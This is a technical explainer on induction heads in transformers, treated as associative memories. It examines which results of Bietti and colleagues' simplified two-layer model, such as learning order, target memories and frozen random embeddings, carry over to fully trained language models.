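# Simplifying assumptions in associative-memory accounts of induction heads, and which results carry over to trained language models

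## Induction heads and weight matrices as memories

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "a b" and later "a" again, the head makes "b" more likely to come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in small two-layer transformers and named them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then found them in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. In these models, the heads form early in training, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

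An induction head's mechanism is simple enough to write down in a few matrices, which makes it a good test case for theories of how training builds a circuit. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) treat each weight matrix as a memory for pairs of vectors and show how gradient descent can fill these memories with the pairs that an induction head needs. Their network is far simpler than any language model in use, with random embeddings that never change and only a few trainable matrices. Each of their conclusions therefore needs to be checked separately for language models that learn all their weights from real text.

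### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of $N$ entries. Write $z_t$ for the token at position $t$. The *embedding* turns it into a vector $w_E(z_t)$ of $d$ numbers, and in the models that Bietti and colleagues study, a second vector $p_t$ marks the position. The sum $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$ is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

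$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers up to that point. Because the layers only ever add, a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote.

*Attention* moves information between positions. An attention head computes a *query* $W_Q x_t$ at the current position and a *key* $W_K x_s$ at every position $s$ up to and including it. The inner product of query and key is a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the residual streams with these weights, multiplies by a *value* matrix $W_V$ and an *output* matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the current position:

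$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad A_{ts} \propto \exp\left(x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the *key-query matrix* $W_K^\top W_Q$ determines where the head attends, while $W_O W_V$ separately determines what it copies from there and in what form. A layer normally has several heads, whose outputs are added together.

The *feed-forward layer* (the MLP in the formula above) processes each position separately. It normally consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, though Bietti and colleagues mostly use a single matrix $W_F$. The *unembedding* $W_U$ holds one output vector $w_U(k)$ for each token $k$. The inner product of $w_U(k)$ with the final residual stream is the *logit* of $k$, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the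 *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. Standard transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer (*layer normalization*), but the formulas above and the theory omit this step.

### An induction head at work

Given the sequence "a b c a", preceded by a start marker like the one in the models of Elhage and colleagues, the model should predict "b".

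In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it, based on position alone, regardless of the tokens. It copies the previous token in a different form. The value and output matrices turn $w_E(a)$ into a new vector $w_1(a) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a)$, where the superscript gives the layer. Position 2 now holds both "b" and "a", and a later layer needs this change of form to tell which is the token itself and which is its predecessor.

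| Position | Token | Residual stream after the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | $w_E(a) + p_1 + w_1(\text{start})$ |
| 2 | b | $w_E(b) + p_2 + w_1(a)$ |
| 3 | c | $w_E(c) + p_3 + w_1(b)$ |
| 4 | a | $w_E(a) + p_4 + w_1(c)$ |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from $w_E(a)$. Its key-query matrix gives a high score wherever the key contains $w_1(a)$, the mark for "preceded by a". Only position 2 has that mark. Position 1 also contains the token "a", but as $w_E(a)$, which doesn't raise the score when it is in the key. So nearly all the attention goes to position 2. The value and output matrices map $w_E(b)$ at that position to the output vector $w_U(b)$, which raises the logit of "b". This mechanism doesn't depend on what "a" and "b" mean, or on whether they appeared together in training.

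The same chain appears in a model trained on ordinary text. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, analyzed a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters, trained on 100 million words of English. One of its induction heads gave the correct earlier position an average attention of 0.70, which fell to 0.01 when they removed the model's two previous-token heads. They also wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialized network, and its induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. Besides previous-token and induction heads, the hand-built version needed three first-layer heads that copy the current token and a first-layer feed-forward block that writes a constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads read this vector so that their attention can depend on position alone. The circuit matches one preceding token and copies one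 token, so it accounts only for exact, short repeats.

### Why one layer is not enough

A single attention head scores a position by comparing what is stored there with what is stored at the current position. Before any layer has run, position 2 in the example contains "b" and position 4 contains "a". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the two share no information. An earlier step therefore has to copy "a" to position 2.

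Elhage and colleagues describe what a one-layer model can learn as a table of *skip-trigrams*, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of some next token. The table is constrained because attention depends on both tokens, while the copied content depends only on the earlier one. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

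Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of one-layer transformers that solve the task. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads of width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves it on all sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with constant $h$ and $m$, and $p$ need only grow like $\log n$.

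In the proof, Alice knows $k$ bits, Bob knows a number $i$, and Bob must learn bit $i$ from a single message from Alice. Since Alice does not know $i$, her message needs at least $k$ bits to work in every case. Alice's bits are placed at every second position of a sequence. Bob puts a question mark just before bit $i$ and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with a question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs bit $i$. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average that splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's, and Alice can summarize her part in roughly $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ bits in total. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, her message would be shorter than the $k$-bit minimum, which is impossible. The argument fails for a two-layer model because the first layer has already mixed neighbouring tokens, so the second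 layer's average no longer splits this way.

The theorem concerns how model size must grow with sequence length, so it does not rule out a one-layer model of ordinary size on short texts. One head of width 128 at 16 bits has $hmp = 2{,}048$, well above a sequence length of 256. The evidence for short texts is experimental. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on artificial character sequences in which a few tokens have a successor that changes from one sequence to the next. When predicting those successors from each token's second occurrence onward, a one-layer model reached about 55% accuracy. A two-layer model reached over 99% when these tokens were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied.

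Olsson and colleagues identified more precisely what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current position's key with the previous one's, using a learned mixing weight. This let a single layer's keys depend on the preceding token, which they otherwise cannot do. One-layer models with this change developed the jump in the use of earlier text that ordinary one-layer models never show.

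### Behaviour and mechanism

There are two ways to say what an induction head is, and they can disagree about the same head.

The behavioural definition comes from Olsson and colleagues, who run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head is an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy (*prefix matching*) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely pick earlier words that would plausibly fit. Olsson and colleagues chose this definition because analysing the weights directly was too hard in large models with feed-forward layers.

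Fittschen and colleagues run the test on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and count a head as an induction head when its average attention to the right position exceeds 0.3, where chance would give about 0.008. They don't require the head to copy, and neither does *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), on the grounds that copying ability is spread over nearly all heads and so does little to distinguish them. But a head can match prefixes well and still copy poorly. In Olsson and colleagues' largest model, one head that also helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying.

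The mechanistic definition describes how the behaviour arises. A previous-token head writes into the residual stream, and a later head builds its keys from that output. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*, and they could identify it from the weights of a small attention-only model.

A head can pass the behavioural test without having this mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's *position*. The later head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This circuit produces the same output without a previous-token head.

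The claim that a result about induction heads "holds in large models" can mean different things. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the evidence from large models is mainly behavioural. It supports the claim that large models contain heads that match and copy. It is much weaker support for the claim that a previous-token head feeds those heads, and it provides almost no evidence about whether their matrices store pairs of vectors in the way Bietti and colleagues describe. Removing heads, as Fittschen and colleagues did, tests the second claim, but testing the third requires examining the matrices themselves.

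### A matrix that stores pairs

The induction head's matching step needs a matrix that gives a high score to $w_E(a)$ together with $w_1(a)$, to $w_E(b)$ together with $w_1(b)$, and so on through the vocabulary. In other words, it needs a list of pairs. An *associative memory* stores such a list in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

Here the $u_i$ are input vectors, the $v_j$ are output vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly the memory links input $i$ to output $j$. Each term $v_j u_i^\top$ is an *outer product*, a matrix made from two vectors. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives $v_j$ scaled by the inner product $u_i^\top x$. If the inputs are *orthonormal* (each has length one, and the inner product of any two is zero), then multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ leaves only the terms that contain $u_i$. If the outputs are orthonormal too, the score $v_j^\top W u_i$ is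 exactly $\alpha_{ij}$.

Countries and capitals, the example in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026), show how this works. Let France be $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and Japan $u_2 = (0, 1)$. Let Paris be $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and Tokyo $v_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which are also orthonormal. Store France–Paris with strength 2 and Japan–Tokyo with strength 1:

$$W = 2\,v_1 u_1^\top + v_2 u_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.8 \\ 1.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

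None of the four entries of $W$ is meaningful on its own, but multiplying $W$ by the France vector $u_1$ gives $W u_1 = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice the Paris vector. The inner product of $W u_1$ with the Paris vector is 2, and with the Tokyo vector it is $-0.96 + 0.96 = 0$, so the lookup correctly returns Paris.

When both countries are fed in at once, the input is $u_1 + u_2 = (1, 1)$ and the output is $(0.4, 2.2)$. The output's inner product with Paris is $0.24 + 1.76 = 2$, and with Tokyo it is $-0.32 + 1.32 = 1$. The memory has mapped each country separately and added the results. With more dimensions, the input could also include a third vector orthogonal to both countries, which would add nothing to the output.

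This property makes the idea usable inside a transformer, where every input is a sum. Position 2 in the earlier example holds $w_E(b) + p_2 + w_1(a)$, and a key-query matrix that has stored pairs only for vectors of the form $w_1(\cdot)$ responds only to the last term. The same property also limits what the memory can store. Bietti and colleagues note that it cannot hold a special answer for the combination "France and Japan", because its response to a sum is always the sum of its responses to each term. Storing such an answer would require a nonlinear memory. The zeros above also depend on exact orthogonality, which random vectors only approximate.

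### How gradient descent fills the memory

Nobody writes these pairs into a language model by hand, so the theory has to explain how they get there. The basic result of Bietti and colleagues concerns a single matrix $W$ between an embedding and the unembedding. The model sees a token $z$, computes logits $W_U W w_E(z)$, and learns to predict a token $y$ under cross-entropy loss, while $W_E$ and $W_U$ stay fixed. The gradient of the loss is then

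$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\right) w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\right],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's predicted probability and $p$ the true one. After any number of gradient steps from a starting matrix $W_0$, with or without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the result has the form

$$c\,W_0 + \sum_{z,k} \alpha_{zk}\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top .$$

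The number $c$ and the strengths $\alpha_{zk}$ depend on how many steps training has taken. Apart from the remnant of $W_0$, this is an associative memory.

The logit of token $k$ is $w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$, which increases fastest when we add a positive multiple of the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$ to $W$. The negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the prediction error, the true probability minus the predicted probability. Each gradient step therefore adds outer products weighted by this error, positive where the model gave a token too little probability and negative where it gave too much. These additions shrink as the predictions improve. Because the embeddings are fixed, every step uses the same set of outer products, and their weights accumulate.

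If there are 65 equally frequent tokens, each with one fixed successor, a model starting from $W = 0$ gives every token probability 1/65. After one gradient step, the weight on each correct pair is 64 times as large in magnitude as the weight on each wrong pair, and has the opposite sign. The loss is convex in $W$, so it has no poor local minima, and further small steps lead towards the best available predictions.

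A weight matrix can learn associations even when its input contains irrelevant information. Bietti and colleagues consider an input $w_E(y) + p_t$, where the task is to output $y$ and the position $t$ is random. The first gradient step depends on the difference between the average input for each answer and the average input overall. Both averages contain the same mean positional vector, which cancels, so after one idealized step the matrix has learned the tokens and ignores the positions.

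The key-query matrices are harder to analyze because they act inside a softmax, where the loss is no longer convex, and the result above does not cover them. Bietti and colleagues calculate the gradient for these matrices only at the very start of training. It again consists of outer products, but it picks out the right pairs only if the induction head's output matrix has already learned its own pairs.

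## The simplified model, its conclusions and what transfer means

An induction head works only when several matrices store the right pairs at the same time, and a result about one matrix doesn't show how gradient descent trains all of them to do so. Bietti and colleagues studied how they are learned together, using an artificial task that rewards copying from context and a transformer simplified enough that they could read off what each trained matrix had stored.

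### The trigger task

Bietti and colleagues counted adjacent pairs of characters in a small file of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters to estimate $\pi_b(j \mid i)$, the probability that character $j$ comes right after character $i$. They then generated sequences of 256 characters from these probabilities, so the training data have the letter patterns of English but contain real words only by chance.

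Each sequence also has $K$ exceptions. A *trigger* is a character whose successor stays the same within a sequence but changes from one sequence to the next. That successor is the trigger's *output token*. With triggers $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and output tokens $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \neq o_k. \end{cases}$$

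Suppose "e" is a trigger whose output token is "m" in one sequence. Then "m" follows every "e" in that sequence, but in the next sequence the output token might be "k". The model can store in its weights that "h" often follows "t", because this *global bigram* holds across the whole training set, but it can't store what follows "e" because that changes between sequences. The only way to predict the token after "e" reliably is to find an earlier "e" in the same sequence and copy what came next.

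Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compare trigger pairs to phrases that recur in a text on one theme, such as "neural network" in a text on machine learning. The comparison is a little loose, since a model can learn "neural network" from its training set as a whole. A closer example would be the surname of a character in an unpublished novel.

Triggers in the task can be *fixed* (the same $K$ characters in every sequence) or *random* (a new set for each sequence), and the output tokens can be drawn uniformly or according to the Shakespeare bigrams. An ordinary two-layer transformer is slightly less accurate on random triggers than on fixed ones, probably because any character might be a trigger. If "t" has occurred once, followed by "o", it is unclear whether "o" will follow every "t" in this sequence or was one of the usual successors.

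The trigger task differs from others in the same literature because it requires both global and local knowledge, so researchers can see which one a model acquires first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a new transition table for every sequence, so memorizing particular pairs doesn't help and the best prediction depends only on context.

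### What the simplified model freezes and trains

Bietti and colleagues didn't analyze the ordinary two-layer transformer directly. They reduced it to a *simplified model* with four trained matrices:

| Treatment | Parts of the transformer |
|---|---|
| Frozen at random starting values | Token embeddings $w_E$, position vectors $p_t$, unembedding vectors $w_U$, and the matrices $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$ |
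| Fixed to the identity matrix | Query matrices $W_Q^1$ and $W_Q^2$ |
| Omitted | Layer normalization, the first feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity in the second, and all but one head per layer |
| Trained | Key matrices $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$, output matrix $W_O^2$, and the linear feed-forward matrix $W_F$ |

Some of these choices restrict the model less than they seem to. Attention scores depend only on the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, so a head with $W_Q$ set to the identity can still produce any score pattern, provided $W_K$ is a full square matrix. Likewise, $W_O^2$ can undo the frozen $W_V^2$, because a random square matrix almost always has an inverse. These choices do change the path of training, because gradient descent updates a single matrix differently from a product of two matrices.

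Freezing the embeddings matters more to the theory because, if they moved during training, each gradient step would add outer products of slightly different vectors, and the sum would no longer have a single term for each pair. The frozen product $W_O^1 W_V^1$ is random, so it maps $w_E(a)$ to a nearly orthogonal vector $w_1(a)$. The simplified model therefore doesn't need to learn this *remapping*.

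### The target memories

Bietti and colleagues wrote down one way to fill the matrices that solves the task, and then compared the trained weights with it. For the induction head, the three target memories are

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k) \left(W_V^2\, w_E(k)\right)^\top,$$

where $T$ is the sequence length, $N$ the vocabulary size and $Q$ the set of characters that can be triggers.

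Because the query matrices are the identity, the attention score from position $t$ to position $s$ is $x_t^\top W_K\, x_s$. The first memory, which forms the previous-token head, pairs each position vector with the one before it. If the vectors are orthogonal, the score is 1 when $s = t-1$ and 0 elsewhere. The second memory pairs a trigger's embedding with its remapped copy, so when the current character is "a", the induction head attends to a position marked "preceded by a". The third memory maps the value vector of the character at that position to the character's unembedding vector, which raises the character's logit.

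If any of the three matrices is empty, the prediction fails or becomes very weak. The formulas specify which vectors are paired, but the strength of each pair also matters. Wang and Sato calculate the attention when every stored pair has strength 1. At position $t$, the previous token receives $e/(t + e - 1)$ of the attention, where $e \approx 2.718$. At position 256 this is about 1%, with the rest spread over the other 255 positions. Raising the strength to 10 would increase the previous token's share to about 99%. Training therefore has to find the right pairs and make them strong enough to dominate the softmax.

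Bietti and colleagues track the contents of each matrix during training with a measure called *memory recall*, the share of intended pairs for which the matrix gives the right partner the highest score. Recall depends only on which partner ranks first, so a first-layer memory with all strengths equal to 1 has perfect recall even though the head hardly attends to the previous token. A rising recall curve is evidence that a matrix has the right contents, but prediction accuracy is still needed to show that the circuit works.

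The feed-forward matrix has its own target, which holds the global bigrams:

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top.$$

When the current character is $i$, this memory gives each possible next character $j$ the logit $\log \pi_b(j \mid i)$, and the softmax turns these logits back into the Shakespeare probabilities. It uses only the current character, so it doesn't depend on attention.

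The model adds the logits from the two mechanisms, which can favor different tokens at a trigger. Suppose the output token in a sequence follows the trigger only once in a thousand times in Shakespeare, while another token follows it half the time. The feed-forward memory gives them logits of about −6.9 and −0.7, so the induction head must add more than 6.2 to the output token's logit for it to win. Wang and Sato point out that these stored logits are never positive, so in this construction global knowledge can only suppress candidates. A pair that never occurs in Shakespeare would have a logit of minus infinity, which no induction head could outweigh, so Wang and Sato set a small minimum probability.

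The conflict depends on the version of the task. With fixed triggers and uniformly drawn output tokens, every character is equally likely to follow a trigger across the training set, so the data doesn't push $W_F$ to favour any of them. With random triggers, or with output tokens that follow the Shakespeare bigrams, $W_F$ learns to favour a trigger's usual successors.

### Conclusions drawn from the simplified model

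Bietti and colleagues report five findings that could hold in fuller transformers:

1. The trained matrices take the form of the target memories.
2. The model learns global bigrams before it forms an induction head.
3. Within the induction head, training fills the output matrix $W_O^2$ first, then the trigger match in $W_K^2$, and then the previous-token memory in $W_K^1$.
4. Learning is slower when there are few triggers, when the triggers are rare characters, or when they change from sequence to sequence.
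5. A model trained with uniformly drawn output tokens generalizes better than one whose output tokens follow the bigram distribution.

Global bigrams plausibly come first because they need only one matrix and the current character, while an induction head needs three interdependent matrices. The same order appeared when Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) added noise to the task in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They used one fixed trigger and replaced its output token half the time with a noise token that was the same in every sequence. The model learned to predict the noise token within the first few steps and picked up the correct output token only later. When they removed the second feed-forward layer after training, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the global association, and attention had handled the copying. Their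 embeddings were still frozen, but their feed-forward layers were nonlinear and they trained both value matrices, so this finding already holds under some changes to the model.

To find out why the induction head's matrices learn in a particular order, Bietti and colleagues trained them alone, without $W_F$, and kept some of them frozen for the first 300 iterations. The output matrix learned its pairs even while both key matrices were frozen, though accuracy remained poor. The key matrices depended on the output matrix learning first. Edelman and colleagues found a related dependence in a task with no fixed triggers and no global bigrams, where the first layer's learning signal grew as the second layer approached its correct weights. This is independent support for the second layer learning before the first.

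The effects of the data have fairly simple explanations, though these are less well established than the effects themselves. The model learns to copy only from repeated triggers, so when triggers are few or rare, each sequence contains fewer useful examples. Random triggers spread those examples over a larger memory, since $W_K^2$ must store a pair for every character that might be a trigger. Uniform output tokens help in a similar way with $W_O^2$, which needs a pair for every character that might be copied. If output tokens follow the Shakespeare bigrams, rare characters are seldom copied during training, and the model can also score fairly well by predicting the usual successor.

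### The induction head in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the order. They prove that three gradient steps, one each on $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, are enough to put the desired associations into these three induction-head matrices.

Before the first step, both key matrices are zero, so every head attends uniformly. At the second occurrence of the trigger, the second-layer head returns an average over all $T$ positions. This average contains slightly more of the correct output token than of any other, by about $1/T$, because that token is certain to have appeared once after the first trigger. This excess causes the gradient to link each character's value vector to its own unembedding vector, which is the target memory for $W_O^2$.

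Once the output matrix is in place, attending to a position that holds the output token improves the prediction, so the second step can train $W_K^2$ to direct attention there. The first layer still averages over everything up to each position, so the trigger's remapped embedding $w_1(q)$ is weakly present from the first trigger onward. Among positions that hold the output token, $w_1(q)$ is strongest directly after the trigger, because earlier positions lack it and the average dilutes it at later ones. The gradient therefore pairs $w_E(q)$ with $w_1(q)$.

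In the third step, the second-layer head already attends to positions that carry $w_1(q)$. The prediction improves when the position after the first trigger attends more to its predecessor, because it then carries more of that vector. The gradient therefore adds the outer product $p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$ for that position, more weakly at late positions. Later matrices in the network have to learn first because the gradient that trains the earlier ones depends on them.

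The argument explains the order persuasively, but it simplifies training in several ways. It uses the *population loss*, the average over all possible sequences, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a batch. It assumes that training takes a few very large steps and updates one matrix at a time, with the others fixed. It also counts the loss only at the second occurrence of a trigger and treats the random embeddings as orthogonal, which is a good approximation only in high dimension.

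Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, describe the argument as heuristic and note that it also needs a vocabulary size $N$ much larger than the context length $T$. One step of the derivation compares a signal of order $1/T$ with an error of order $T/N$, so the signal is clearly larger only when $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. For sequences of 256 characters, $T^2$ is 65,536, about a thousand times the 65 characters in the experiments. At the experimental values, the signal would be about 0.004 and the error bound about 3.9, ignoring constants. The simplified model learns the task anyway, so the bound is probably pessimistic, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiments it is meant to explain.

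Other theoretical work removes some of these idealizations and adds others. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent drives the loss towards zero in a two-layer transformer, assuming the context is much longer than the vocabulary. They also use a different task, in which each sequence has its own random transition table and the head must average over every earlier occurrence of the current token.

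Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, replace the population loss with a finite sample. They take one large step on a value matrix and one on a key-query matrix, and prove that the right associations still form given enough sequences. With a single trigger, the required number of sequences grows at least like $N^5$ for the value matrix and $N^3$ for the key-query matrix, before other factors. For $N = 65$ characters, those powers are about 1.2 billion and 275,000. Their one-layer model receives the previous token as part of each embedding, so the result doesn't cover how a previous-token head forms.

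### Dropping several assumptions at once

Bietti and colleagues also tested a more realistic version in case the simplified model was unrepresentative. They trained the embeddings, replaced the linear feed-forward layer with a nonlinear one that uses ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), and restored layer normalization before each layer. The loss and memory-recall curves were similar to those of the simplified model.

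This result makes it unlikely that the main findings are artefacts of the simplifications taken together, but it is much less informative about any single one. The three changes can be combined in eight ways, and the check compares only the model with none of them and the model with all of them. Their effects could also cancel. For example, trained embeddings might speed up learning while normalization slows it down, so that the combined curve looks unchanged. The check also didn't vary the number of heads, though Bietti and colleagues ran a separate variant with four.

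The task also stayed the same. The more realistic model still received sequences generated from a 65-character bigram table, in which one preceding character always identifies the right place to copy from. Natural text has longer dependencies, approximate repeats and many sources of information that compete with copying, so similar curves on the trigger task are weak evidence about what happens on natural text.

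### Four levels of transfer

Whether a result "transfers" to a fuller model depends on what has to stay the same. It helps to separate four levels:

| Level | What the two models share | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both continue repeated patterns | Predictions and attention on test sequences |
| Circuit | Both do so with a previous-token head that feeds a matching head, and with matrices that store the corresponding pairs | Removal of heads, and inspection of the weights |
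| Learning order | Both acquire the parts in the same sequence | Measurements at many points during training |
| Rates | Learning time depends in the same way on context length, trigger frequency and so on | Repeated training runs with these quantities varied |

A result can hold at one level and fail at the next. Kawata and colleagues show this with a version of the trigger task in which one trigger appears twice. In their training data, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens precede the first trigger, and another $\ell$ separate its output token from the second trigger. With $\ell = 10$, the first trigger is at position 11, its output token at position 12, and the second trigger at position 23. A model can find the output token by matching the trigger, as an induction head does, or it can ignore which tokens appear and learn that position 23 should copy from position 12. Both methods reach 100% accuracy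 on the training data.

An induction head and a model that has learned to copy from the midpoint give different outputs when the two gaps differ. If 10 tokens come before the first trigger and 20 come between the pair and the second trigger, the output token is still at position 12, but the second trigger is now at position 33. The midpoint model copies an irrelevant token from position 17, while the induction head still copies the correct one from position 12.

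Which method wins depends on how varied the training data are. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. Kawata and colleagues measure variety with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell / \ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell / \ell}.$$

If every sequence has the same gap, $R = 1$. If the gaps range evenly from 10 to 19, $R$ falls to about 0.14. The model learns an induction head when $R$ is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, and it learns the positional shortcut when $R$ is well above that threshold. Varied gaps weaken the shortcut because each position pair is trained only by sequences with one particular gap. A larger pool of triggers weakens the induction head because each trigger match is trained only by sequences with that trigger. This fits Bietti and colleagues' finding that random triggers slow learning.

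After one gradient step, the key-query matrix in this model is a sum of outer products that includes both the position pairs and the trigger match. Both methods are therefore associative memories. Finding that a trained matrix stores pairs of vectors doesn't show that the circuit has transferred, because the pairs might be the wrong ones. The usual test for induction heads has a related weakness, because it uses a block of random tokens repeated twice in a row. Every correct match is then the same distance back, so a head that always looks back that far would also pass.

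The circuit can also vary between training runs on the same data. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied attention-only transformers in which several circuits can solve the same task. The random starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of starting weights that led to each one. And a model can have the right circuit without showing the behaviour, as when a strong global bigram outweighs the induction head's contribution.

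Two simplified models differ in the order in which their layers learn. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, the second layer learns to match before the first layer learns to copy. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a two-attention-layer model with relative positions, several first-layer heads and a normalized feed-forward layer. When each token depends on just one earlier token, training this model ends in an induction head. The feed-forward layer learns first, then the copying heads in the first layer, and finally the second attention layer. The difference may come from the design, since the second layer in Chen and colleagues' model compares features from the start and only has to learn how sharply to do so.

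Agreement on the circuit and the order in which its parts emerge doesn't establish how long they take to emerge. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a two-layer attention-only model on a task with $N$ pairs of items and labels, where the model must recall the label of one item. All the parts train together, and they emerge in the same order as in the simplified model: output, match, previous token. For orthonormal inputs and weights that start at zero, the paper proves that the output part emerges in time proportional to $N$ and the whole induction head in time proportional to $N^2$. The three-step theorem gives no comparable rates because it uses exactly one step per matrix at any context length.

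## Frozen random token embeddings

The target memories of the simplified model work because their vectors are random, nearly orthogonal and fixed. In ordinary language models, the embeddings are trained together with all the other weights, so they develop structure. In some tasks they store facts that the theory assigns to the weight matrices. However, an induction head places weaker requirements on its embeddings than a memory for facts does.

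### What near-orthogonality provides

Bietti and colleagues draw every embedding at random, with $d$ independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$. Each vector has length close to 1, and the inner product of two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.09 at their usual width of $d = 128$. Multiplying a vector by a frozen random matrix roughly preserves its length.

The main benefit of frozen random token embeddings is that researchers can read a trained matrix one stored pair at a time, as they do when measuring memory recall, because the other pairs and the random starting weights add little to each pair's score.

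Near-orthogonality also makes it clear what each matrix does. When the token, position and remapped vectors in the residual stream barely overlap, the first key matrix can respond to positions and the second to preceding tokens. If training made some position vectors resemble token vectors, a high attention score could come from either kind of vector.

Fixed embeddings also make the loss convex when an output matrix trains alone, because each logit is then a linear function of the matrix's entries. If the matrix maps single tokens to their successors and the embeddings are linearly independent, the gradient is zero only when every prediction error is zero, so a minimum gives the true probabilities. When the embeddings train too, the logit $w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$ is a product of three changing quantities, and the loss is no longer convex.

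### Interference between stored pairs

Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough that the small overlaps between random vectors don't matter, and they leave a precise analysis to later work. A short calculation shows when this assumption is reasonable.

Store $N$ pairs with equal strength, $W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top$, where all the vectors are random and independent, and look up the input $u_k$. The right partner scores about 1. A wrong partner $v_j$ scores

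$$v_j^\top W u_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (v_j^\top v_i)(u_i^\top u_k).$$

In the term with $i = j$, the first factor is about 1 and the second has variance $1/d$. In the term with $i = k$, the second factor is about 1 and the first has variance $1/d$. Each of the other $N - 2$ terms multiplies two independent overlaps, so its variance is $1/d^2$. The terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of a wrong score is about

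$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{N}{d^2}}.$$

A lookup succeeds only if the right partner beats all the wrong ones, so the largest wrong score matters most. Treating the wrong scores as Gaussian gives these estimates:

| Sizes | $N$ | $d$ | Standard deviation of a wrong score | Typical largest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger task | 65 | 128 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
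| Close to Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

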